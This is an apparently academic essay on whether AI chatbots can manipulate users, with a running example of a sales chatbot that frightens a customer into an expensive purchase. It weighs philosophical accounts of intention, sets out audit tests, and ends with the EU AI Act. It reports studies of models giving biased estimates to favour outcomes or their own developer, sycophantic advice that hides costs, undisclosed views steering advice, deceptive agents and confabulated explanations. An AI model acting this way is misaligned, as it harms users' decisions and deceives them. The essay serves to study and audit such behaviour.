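Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that manipulators who lie, tempt people or play on their emotions are all trying to give someone a faulty state of mind. A belief is faulty if it is false or irrelevant to the choice, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. What counts as faulty depends on the manipulator's own opinion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reconstructs the account as saying that A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fit A's ideals for R less closely than they otherwise would. A salesman who frightens Ruth about her laptop therefore manipulates her if he thinks the laptop is sound, but not if he wrongly believes it is about to fail.

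Noggle has since revised the account. In his 2025 version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is influence that works by causing a mistake. This definition also covers pressure such as nagging, which he thinks succeeds when people act against their own better judgement.

Marcia Baron's weaker condition requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. A salesman who will say anything to get a sale meets this condition, even if he never sets out to mislead anyone. He also doesn't need to be aware of his aim. The encyclopedia pairs Baron's view with an example from Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant presents to neglectful relatives to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend that.

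One reason to include intention is to separate manipulation from accident. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a very tall person who intimidates others without meaning to. Each account also has its own reason. For Susser and colleagues, the harm of manipulation is that someone else takes over a person's choices, which seems to require a manipulator with ends of their own. Noggle wanted manipulation to resemble lying, which depends on what the speaker believes. This helps explain why lying is wrong even when the lie happens to be true. Without the influencer's beliefs, his account would have no standard for judging the influence. For Baron, the fault is the manipulator's lack of concern for the other person as someone who makes their own decisions. In each case, including intention also means there is someone to blame.

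These accounts face objections even when the manipulator is human. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk points out that people can manipulate openly. In one of his examples, a father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She knows what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's ploy stops being manipulation the moment the customer sees through it, even though the salesman has done nothing differently.

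Werner's objection to Noggle involves Egon, an extreme narcissist who believes that the ideal state for anyone else is whatever serves Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon can deceive and frighten people without manipulating them, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them. The example shows that a manipulator's intentions and beliefs can be a poor guide to what is wrong with the influence, though it doesn't show that manipulation is possible without intention.

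### The argument that chatbots cannot manipulate

If these accounts are right to require intention, there is a short argument about Ruth's chatbot:

1. Manipulation requires a manipulator with an intention.
2. Chatbots have no intentions.
3. Therefore, chatbots do not manipulate anyone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but one can accept it and still hold that the chatbot changed Ruth's plan, that the change harmed her, and that the retailer ought to prevent it. The conclusion also leaves open whether a person used the chatbot to manipulate her.

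Someone who concludes that a chatbot cannot literally manipulate could still call it manipulative in a loose sense, to draw attention to the harm and to the people responsible for it. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss this option in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). People similarly say that a crime scene "suggests" a struggle without believing that the scene has a mind. Sven Nyholm uses the term "manipulation-like" for influence of this kind.

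In a chapter in the same collection, Klenk separates whether something manipulates from whether someone has been manipulated. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Ruth's purchase might meet that condition even if there was no manipulator.

Still, if a scheming salesman had typed the same replies, nearly everyone would agree that he had manipulated her. Those who think the chatbot also manipulated her can resist the argument in three ways.

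### Does the intention belong to the company?

Someone might argue that a chatbot, like a forged letter, doesn't manipulate people, and that the manipulator is whoever uses it. This argument works well when an operator tells the chatbot to manipulate. If the retailer instructs it to frighten customers into buying the £900 laptop, the retailer has the intention and the chatbot is its tool. Most of the steering experiments are like this, with researchers giving the instructions.

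Attributing manipulation to a system's designer works less well when the designer didn't intend the effect. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the same four philosophers as "Manipulative Machines", describes an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and adverts that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political persuasion extremist videos calling for insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some watch because they sympathise and others because they are appalled. The engineer expected none of this, yet at least the appalled viewers seem to have been manipulated into watching.

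Ruth's case resembles an existing practice. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes software that compares two versions of a web page and automatically installs the more effective one. A designer who wanted only a good page can end up with one that exploits its visitors. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o also urged users to act impulsively, and there is no sign that the company wanted that.

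The retailer aimed to get customers to buy, and it let software choose the means without checking them. That looks like an aim combined with recklessness, so under Baron's condition the retailer may have manipulated Ruth without knowing what the chatbot told her. But the engineer at Instagram wanted to show people what already interested them, which is harder to describe as an aim to change what they did. And if a retailer had read hundreds of conversations, removed every scare tactic it found and missed this one, it would still have aimed to sell laptops, but it would not have been reckless.

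The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that an algorithm could also be called manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. If two retailers then ran identical chatbots that sent identical messages, and only one retailer had been careless, only that retailer's chatbot would be manipulative. This makes sense for assigning blame, since people also judge careful and careless drivers differently after the same collision. But it is odd from Ruth's point of view, because her reasoning would have suffered in the same way with either retailer.

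### Can there be manipulation without intention?

Another way to resist the argument is to reject its first premise. Some philosophers define manipulation mainly by its effect. Anne Barnhill describes it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably against the person's interests. She leaves open whether the influencer must intend this. Pepp and colleagues note that if intention isn't required, even Facebook's advertising algorithm would count as manipulating people if it made them want shoes they couldn't afford.

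They then raise a problem for this approach. Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around alcohol. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner. He feels a strong longing for the excitement of that relationship and wants to buy a drink. The stranger has directly influenced Daniel's desires and emotions for the worse, but clearly hasn't manipulated him. The same problem arises with objects. Jane, who is superstitious, mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and is afraid to step on it, but nobody would say that the mud manipulated her.

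To exclude these cases, Pepp and colleagues add the condition that a feature or piece of behaviour manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence that person, or others like them, in that way. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, since its effect on Daniel plays no part in why it looks as it does. Joan's behaviour does, since she gives her presents partly because such presents make neglectful relatives feel guilty. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a full definition would combine it with an account of the effect, such as Barnhill's.

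Ruth's chatbot meets the condition. The software kept the frightening version because frightening people sold more laptops. Training on users' approval can work the same way. In the earlier example of a chatbot with two styles of answer, Style B became more common because moving people to an easier goal earned better ratings.

Imitation is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth that an offer ends tonight, and it does so only because advertisements in its training text often contain that line. The advertisers used the line because it worked on customers, but the chatbot produces it because it is a likely continuation. Whether the chatbot meets the condition depends on whether the explanation for its output can include the advertisers' reasons. If it can, copied sales talk may qualify too.

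Klenk's account also doesn't require intention, though an earlier version did. *(Online) Manipulation* defined manipulation as careless influence, in which someone intentionally uses a method to influence another person but disregards whether it reveals any reasons that person has to respond as intended. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces the intention with a function. It defines manipulation as influence directed at a goal, using a method that wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk also changed the term from "careless" to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan with great care.

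Function can distinguish manipulation from accident even when no one intends to manipulate. Klenk's example is a website that makes a subscription hard to cancel. The design is there because it keeps people paying, even if no designer set out to trap them. The frightening replies have the function of selling laptops in the same sense. They were selected without regard to whether they show Ruth a good reason to buy one.

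The two accounts disagree about a chatbot that persuades people by giving them good reasons. Klenk discusses a politician who uses sound arguments only because she thinks they will win votes. On his view she manipulates her audience, since she would drop the arguments if something else worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of conversations about political issues suggests that a chatbot trained only to persuade might well learn to supply facts. If the facts were accurate and relevant, Klenk could still call the chatbot manipulative. Under Barnhill's definition with the added condition, it would not be manipulative, because the listener's beliefs wouldn't fall short of any ideal.

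This exposes Klenk to the objection that his account counts too many things as manipulation. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview chooses the suit to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons for hiring them. Klenk uses this example against another theory, but the suit seems to count as manipulation on his own theory too. A language model's replies might all count as well, because training made them likely by rewarding accurate prediction or high ratings, and neither is the same as revealing reasons. Klenk concedes that generative AI might be necessarily manipulative, in which case the label couldn't be used to tell an honest chatbot from the one that frightened Ruth.

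Part of his answer is that "manipulation" in his sense is morally neutral. He suspects, for example, that parents often manipulate young children permissibly. This makes the smart suit harmless, but it also means that calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it.

Looking at what the training rewarded gives a better answer. If a developer rewards a chatbot for telling customers about cheaper repairs when these would meet their needs, the chatbot mentions the £40 repair partly because that reveals a reason. Its replies then have a different function from those of a chatbot rewarded only for sales. Klenk also suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. A difference would suggest indifference, though turning this comparison into a reliable test is a separate problem. Training usually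 combines several rewards, so one reply may have several functions, and the answer may be a matter of degree.

Someone could still object that "manipulate" ordinarily implies an intention, so these philosophers are describing something else. Pepp and colleagues partly accept this. They suspect there is no single ordinary concept and suggest asking which concept would be most useful. One that includes algorithms would identify systematic sources of bad influence while excluding one-off events such as Daniel's encounter. It would also let regulators examine what a system does and why, without judging anyone's private thoughts.

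The drawback of a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intentions is that it separates manipulation from blame. Baron objects to similar talk about institutions, and would say that advertisers, rather than advertising, manipulate people. A retailer might say that its chatbot did the manipulating and deny responsibility. Pepp and colleagues draw the opposite lesson in their blog post, arguing that companies should take precautions before releasing algorithms that might manipulate people. But that duty doesn't follow from the definition without a further argument about what companies owe the people who use their products.

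### Do language models have intentions?

One can also reject the second premise and say that chatbots do have intentions. The best-known way to do this draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can look at its physical make-up, look at what its designer built it to do, or treat it as a rational agent. The third method, which he called the intentional stance, involves working out what the thing ought to believe and want, then predicting that it will do whatever serves its wants given its beliefs. In his view, if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour in a wide range of situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and nothing further has to be found inside it.

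This doesn't make everything an agent. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. We could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that it will stay put, which we already knew. By contrast, someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing how it works.

Whether the stance applies to Ruth's chatbot depends on how it responds when circumstances change. Suppose she explains that she backs up all her files, so she wouldn't lose them in a breakdown. If the chatbot switches to warning about the inconvenience of repairs, and then offers monthly payments when she mentions the price, describing it as wanting to sell her the laptop helps predict its behavior. If it keeps warning about lost files, or warns a customer who has already bought a new laptop, it is better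 described as repeating something that training made likely.

Research on the internal workings of language models provides some evidence that they can work towards an end. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. The planned ending shaped the words before it, much as an end shapes the choice of means in Bratman's theory of planning. However, the plan covered only one line of verse, which is very different from a lasting aim to change what someone buys.

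In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of several leading theories. They also reject the usual sceptical arguments, including the claim that models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without regard to meaning. But an intention also requires a stable disposition to act, and they find the evidence that models have one inconclusive.

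The game of twenty questions illustrates the doubt about stability. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds consider a chatbot that offers to think of an object while the user asks up to twenty questions. If the user gives up and has the chatbot generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that such a chatbot is better understood as playing a character than as having that character's beliefs and aims. On this view, Ruth's chatbot might play a pushy salesman without wanting a sale.

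This argument is weaker against a system that writes down a goal, such as a sales target, and consults it before each reply. The note can then serve some of the functions of a person's commitment, by ruling out alternatives and keeping later steps consistent with earlier ones. Role-playing doesn't make the influence harmless either, since a customer may be frightened into spending £900 by a real salesman or by a system playing one.

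Critics of Dennett object that prediction is too easy a standard. He saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a creature with real beliefs, and many philosophers think this leaves out what matters about having a mind, which for some is consciousness. But Baron and Manne accept that people can manipulate without being aware of their aims, so a chatbot's lack of awareness would not by itself settle whether it can manipulate, though it would matter more for blame. Even if Ruth's chatbot has an aim in Dennett's sense, it doesn't follow that anyone could fairly resent it or hold it responsible.

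Some accounts of manipulation require more than an intention. Noggle's original account also requires the manipulator to have a view of what is ideal for Ruth. If we take at face value the written reasoning of the models that Williams and colleagues trained, the models would be sincere and therefore, like Egon, not manipulative. But if that reasoning is unreliable, it is unclear how else we could tell what a chatbot's ideals for Ruth are, or whether it has any.

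### What each account implies about Ruth

The table shows how the accounts apply to the chatbot that frightened Ruth into a more expensive plan, assuming that the retailer neither wanted nor foresaw the frightening replies.

| Account | If the chatbot has no intentions | If the chatbot intends the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if Ruth could not easily have noticed |
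| Noggle (1996): an attempt to cause a faulty state of mind | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if her fear is excessive by the chatbot's own standard |
| Baron: an aim plus recklessness about means | Not by the chatbot, but perhaps by the retailer | Manipulation, if a chatbot can be reckless |
| Lack of care by the designer | Manipulation, if the retailer took too little care | The same |
| Loose talk | "Manipulation-like" | Depends on which stricter account is correct |
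| Pepp and colleagues, combined with Barnhill's account of the effect | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Recklessness is uncertain in Baron's row because it implies failing to show the concern one ought to show. A chatbot can lack concern for Ruth, but it is unclear whether it ought to have any.

Small changes to the story would alter some of the verdicts. If Ruth had noticed what the chatbot was doing and bought the laptop anyway, Susser and colleagues would no longer call it successful manipulation. If the warnings had been accurate and proportionate to the risk, the chatbot would not count as manipulative under the combined account in the sixth row, but it would under Klenk's if the software had still selected the warnings only for their effect on sales. If the retailer had picked this version at random, the sales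 it produced would no longer explain why it was in use, and someone would have to look back to the chatbot's training to find out whether its warnings had any function. Ruth couldn't learn this from her conversation, which would read the same in every case.

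## What could stand in for intention in a test?

Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth's chatbot intended to sell her a laptop, but someone testing it needs a criterion they can apply now. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for intention, some based on what a system's training rewarded and others on how the system behaves when circumstances change.

### Did the person's response benefit the system?

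Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, leave intention out. On their definition, a message from a language agent, an AI system that acts only by producing text, is manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the agent and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- It left the person in a faulty mental state, such as unfounded fear.
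- It put the person under pressure, because the agent would impose some cost if they refused.

"Benefit" here means a better score on the training objective. If the retailer trained its chatbot on sales, Ruth's purchase benefits the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot can care about sales. This condition separates manipulation from error. Suppose a chatbot trained only for accuracy wrongly told Ruth that her laptop was about to fail. She might buy a new one as a result, but her purchase wouldn't improve the chatbot's score, so the false claim would be an error. The distinction matters because developers can't prevent every error but can change what training rewards.

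Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition is broad. It could cover a joke that briefly misleads the listener or a story with a plot twist. They accept this because they would rather know about harmless influence than miss the harmful kind.

The training objective can also miss some cases. A chatbot that copies "this offer ends tonight" from advertisements may gain nothing when Ruth hurries. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore examine the whole training setup, including the data. They describe possible definitions of manipulation along four axes:

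- **Incentive:** whether influencing people improved the system's score in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system "can be understood as" reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation, partly because of the difficulty of handling intent. If the definition leaves intent out, a system that manipulated someone once, while trying random actions in training, could count as a manipulator. Including intent means testers have to measure it, and researchers haven't agreed on how. The phrase "can be understood as" treats intent as a useful way to describe a system, much like Dennett's intentional stance, and Carroll and colleagues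 add that it implies nothing about the system's moral status. A later paper on intention by Ward and colleagues objects to a similar phrase of Carroll and colleagues', "as if it were pursuing an incentive", because its meaning is unclear.

### Conditions from criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from what courts require to establish intent. On this definition, a system directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed to bring it about. Carroll and colleagues' summary replaces the last condition with a requirement that the result benefit the system.

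The original condition is easier to meet. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if the system chose an action over another that it estimated was less likely to produce the result. Courts reason similarly about someone who fires a loaded gun at another person. Ruth's chatbot could have recommended the £40 repair, which would have made a purchase less likely, so recommending the laptop counts as aiming at the purchase. But a chatbot that sincerely recommended the repair would also meet the condition, since it could have recommended the laptop. Ashton's conditions can identify intended influence, but they can't determine whether it is manipulative.

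Ashton also covers what lawyers call oblique intent, which concerns side effects. Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. A chatbot that aimed only at a sale would obliquely intend Ruth to miss her June date if it predicted that she almost certainly would. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives a formal version that doesn't require knowing the system's utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome. The tester still has to find out what the system predicted.

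### Would the system act differently if the outcome were certain?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

In a simplified form of their definition, π is the way an agent behaves, π̂ is another way it could have behaved, and U is its utility. Y is a set of outcomes that follow from π. The agent intends those outcomes if, for some π̂,

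E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. In words, the agent could have behaved differently and expected to do at least as well, provided it got the same outcomes anyway. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which Y is fixed, so that luck doesn't count. A video app whose user falls asleep with it running doesn't intend those hours of viewing.

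Suppose Ruth's chatbot gets 10 points for making a sale and loses 1 for giving a long sales pitch. The pitch persuades her to buy and earns 9 points, while a plain answer would have earned 0. If she were going to buy either way, a plain answer would earn 10 and the chatbot would skip the pitch, so the chatbot intended the sale. Buying also means she takes longer to pay off her debt. If that delay were certain but the sale still depended on the pitch, a plain answer would still earn 0 and the chatbot would still give the pitch, so the delay was a side effect.

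Testers seldom know a system's utility, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that needs only behaviour:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y)

The system intends an outcome if making that outcome certain changes what it does. Here M is the situation, M_Y is the same situation with the outcomes in Y made certain, and Γ gives the system's behaviour in each. As before, Y must be no larger than necessary. The two definitions provably agree for an agent that always behaves optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. For other systems, the second can find intention where there is none. For example, a thermostat switches off the heating when the room is warm enough, so under this definition it would seem to intend a warm room.

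The behavioural definition has been tried on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this definition, the change showed that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but carried on when the user said "apple". These were single demonstrations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably the model behaves this way.

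### Why language models are hard to test

The substitutes require a tester to find out different things.

| Substitute | What the tester has to find out |
|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | What training rewarded, and what went on in the person's mind |
| Carroll and colleagues | The whole training setup, whether the system seems to plan, what the person knew, and how they would otherwise have fared |
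| Ashton | What else the system could have done, and what it predicted would follow |
| Ward and colleagues, with utility | How the system values outcomes, and how it represents the situation |
| Ward and colleagues, from behaviour | How its behaviour changes when an outcome becomes certain |

A language model contains no readable list of what it values. Knowing how its developer trained it isn't enough to identify those values, because the finished model may not be working towards any of the scores used in training. Its world model, meaning whatever it represents about how events lead to other events, is also implicit in billions of numbers, so nobody can look up whether it predicted that a warning would frighten Ruth.

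Persuasive skill is not good evidence of such predictions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a simple bot that changed its choice only when it received the right information. o3 succeeded 65% of the time when it was told what the bot knew and valued, but only 6% of the time when it had to find this out by asking. That was no better than chance, while people who had to ask succeeded 29% of the time. Yet o3 persuaded human participants in 51% of games even without being told what they knew. It may have relied on rhetoric that works on most people, though Moore and colleagues note that it may also have done badly with the bot because the bot was so uncooperative.

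Some newer models can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to move characters and objects between rooms so that each character ended up believing something specific. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and outperformed the human participants, although its success depended more on the setting than theirs did. A tester therefore can't assume that a current model is unable to foresee its effect on a user.

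Asking a model what it intended is an unreliable test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Models typically said the word was an accident. But when the researchers also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason.

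Behavioural tests avoid these problems but are sensitive to wording. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added one sentence. Even a neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Ward and colleagues found a more awkward example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence made the outcome certain, but it probably also alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If this second effect is ignored, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

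### Testing open and locked choices

An auditor could apply the same idea to the retailer's chatbot. Suppose the auditor sends it messages from 1,000 scripted customers with slow laptops. Half haven't decided what to do, and the other half have already bought the £900 laptop and can't return it. All ask how a new laptop compares with a repair. Raters who can't see the customers' messages count a reply as steering if it exaggerates the danger of keeping an old laptop or belittles repairs. The table shows two possible results.

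| Choice open | Choice locked | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of replies steer | 12% | 28 points (23 to 33) |
| 40% of replies steer | 39% | 1 point (−5 to 7) |

If steering falls to 12%, most of it depends on there being a sale to influence. If it stays at 39%, the chatbot seems to steer whenever old laptops come up, even without a sale to influence. This can frighten Ruth just as badly, and it would still count as manipulation under functional accounts if software had selected the behavior for its effect on sales.

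However, the fall to 12% has an innocent explanation. Even an honest adviser would stop recommending a laptop to someone who had already bought it, because the advice would be pointless. To rule this out, the auditor could ask for a fact that should be the same for everyone, such as the chance that a five-year-old laptop will fail within a year. If the chatbot told undecided customers 60% and those who had already bought 25%, this explanation wouldn't account for the gap. The chatbot might still be overcautious with people who can act on a warning. To check, the auditor could repeat the test with instructions from a repair shop instead of the retailer. The warnings should stay the same if the chatbot is being cautious, but change if it is steering customers towards the operator's sales.

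The test also needs a control for wording. A third group could mention buying a laptop bag, which leaves the main choice open. If steering fell from 40% to 34% in that group, 6 points of the 28-point drop would be due to the wording and only 22 to the locked choice.

A steady 39% can mislead too. The chatbot might keep praising the new laptop to sell a warranty, or because it doesn't treat the sale as final. The auditor could add customers who have no means of buying a laptop. Steering that depends on making a sale should stop whether the sale is certain or impossible.

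### Experiments with recent models

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed the consequences of a model's answer without changing the correct answer. In one task, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have and mentioned a bet. An estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it would send money to a bad cause. The researchers swapped the causes in other runs. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its figures as honest.

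Other tasks were closer to real decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. Claude models also described the research on whether interesting work matters differently depending on which company had offered the user a duller job. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI.

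These answers depended on their consequences, or at least on which company was involved, which is what the open-or-locked test is meant to detect. But the giraffe result doesn't prove that the models were pursuing the donation for its own sake. One Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the good cause to win, so it may have been trying to please the user. A result of no bias is also ambiguous. Betley and colleagues point out that a model may keep its values out of its answers, or it may have no preference between the outcomes.

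In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's own position affects its advice. They first made six models choose a side on 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. Then, in new conversations, users leaned towards one side or the other. Judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores favouring the model's side. If replies scored +3 when the user agreed with the model and +1 when the user disagreed, the influence of the model's position would be the average, 2, and the influence of the user's would be half the difference, 1.

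When asked to argue for a given side, all six models did so with almost no trace of their own position. When users wanted help thinking a question through, the models' positions influenced the replies more, by amounts that varied widely between models and topics. Replies one-sidedly criticised the user's view 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% when it had chosen the same one. Of the replies that criticised the user's view, 85% didn't disclose that the model had a view.

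The researchers also compared users who faced a decision themselves with users who were discussing a question someone had put to them. The model's position influenced both groups about equally. If models steered in order to change decisions, one might expect them to have more influence on users who had a decision to make, so this looks more like habit. The comparison is an imperfect test because the users without a decision to make still had opinions that the model could influence.

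*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) describes an audit in which models used a similar mix of persuasive techniques across 15 types of user response, including corrections and expressions of emotion. There were exceptions, such as more compliments when users told anecdotes. The overall similarity also fits habit better than pursuit of an effect, though a model may use one mix because it works on most people.

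### What auditors and developers can use

For an auditor who can't see how a system was trained, the behavioural definition from Ward and colleagues is the most practical substitute for intention. The auditor only needs to send messages and compare the replies, with a neutral control and enough repetitions to allow for chance. Testing whole conversations is better than testing single questions, because a model can recommend one thing when asked directly and another after several turns with a user, as ChatGPT did with charitable donations.

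Auditors can also check whether a model errs more in one direction. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) pairs equally difficult questions, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other "no". If a model is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second, its score for this imbalance is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A score of zero means no preference. An auditor could adapt this by asking about laptop faults that justify buying a replacement and faults that don't. The paper treats a high score as a sign of a hidden goal, but not as proof of deception on its own.

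An auditor also can't infer manipulation just because a chatbot says something only when it could affect the user's decision, since good advice does this too. The auditor can add a second condition, that the influence works through one of the faulty routes Kenton and colleagues list. A chatbot that exaggerates the risk of failure only while Ruth can still buy meets both conditions. One that tells her the true repair price only while she can still use it meets only the first.

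Developers know what training rewarded, so they can apply Kenton and colleagues' full definition. They can also test the cause directly by retraining the chatbot without the reward for sales and seeing whether the frightening replies become rarer. But a system doesn't always learn to pursue what training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the far right of a video game level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, and by the behavioural definition it had never intended to get the coin. Developers therefore need behavioural tests as well.

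Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Pradhan and colleagues trained linear probes on three open models. One model, Ministral, followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a probe could still identify the side Ministral had chosen 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%. Pushing the internal activity against the model's own side reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen, while a random push of the same size did not. At full strength, the push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, though a weaker push moved them in the same direction. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that internal activity predicted agents' deception before it appeared in their behaviour, and that altering this activity made them more honest.

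An internal position can tilt a model's advice without the model aiming to change the user's mind. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing a plan from an accident. Its agents promised to cooperate in a game, and some had already planned to break the promise. Others meant to keep it, but the game randomly reversed their move. A classifier using the agents' internal activity distinguished the two cases perfectly, while one using their messages did only slightly better than chance. However, only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, and the researchers could label them because they had built the accidents into the game. A developer studying real conversations with customers like Ruth would have no such labels.

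## What do law and company rules require when nobody meant it?

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose assistant on users' approval ratings. Ruth tells it that her £500 card payments are wearing her down. The assistant praises her honesty, tells her she deserves some breathing space, and suggests paying only the interest until life is calmer. It doesn't mention what that will cost. Ruth gives the reply a thumbs up and drops her plan to clear the debt by June. Nobody at the company wanted this, but replies like this earned good ratings in training.

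At 24% interest, Ruth will pay about £720 in interest over the next year and still owe £3,000 on her card. If she had kept paying £500 a month, she would have cleared the card in July and paid about £230 in interest. Whether the company has broken a rule depends on whether the rule covers the company's aims, the assistant's methods or the effect on Ruth.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It covers AI systems that companies supply or use in the EU, so suppose that Ruth has moved to Dublin and kept her British card. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits supplying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

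1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. They do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
4. The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

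Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same conditions about objective or effect and about harm, but doesn't require that the system impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

The main guide to both provisions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the provisions authoritatively. The Commission wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly, since violations can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

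The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. Ruth didn't know the cost of paying only the interest, or that the assistant's training had favoured comforting replies. If the assistant had shown her the £720 and she had still chosen the breathing space, its advice would look much more like lawful persuasion, which the prohibition doesn't cover.

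The fourth condition resembles the definition of plan-level influence, because it compares what the person decided with what they would have decided otherwise. Regulators can act before people have made bad decisions if there is sufficient evidence that the system is likely to have this effect. They would normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but when a system tailors its influence to individuals, they can consider its effect on a particular person instead.

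### "Purposefully" and "effect"

The first two conditions seem to conflict, because "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate, while "or the effect" suggests that intent isn't needed. A company could reconcile them by arguing that it breaks the rule only if it chose the technique on purpose, whether or not it wanted the result. On this reading, a shop that deliberately added a false countdown to its chatbot would break the rule even if it never meant to distort anyone's judgement. The company behind Ruth's assistant would not, because nobody there chose the technique.

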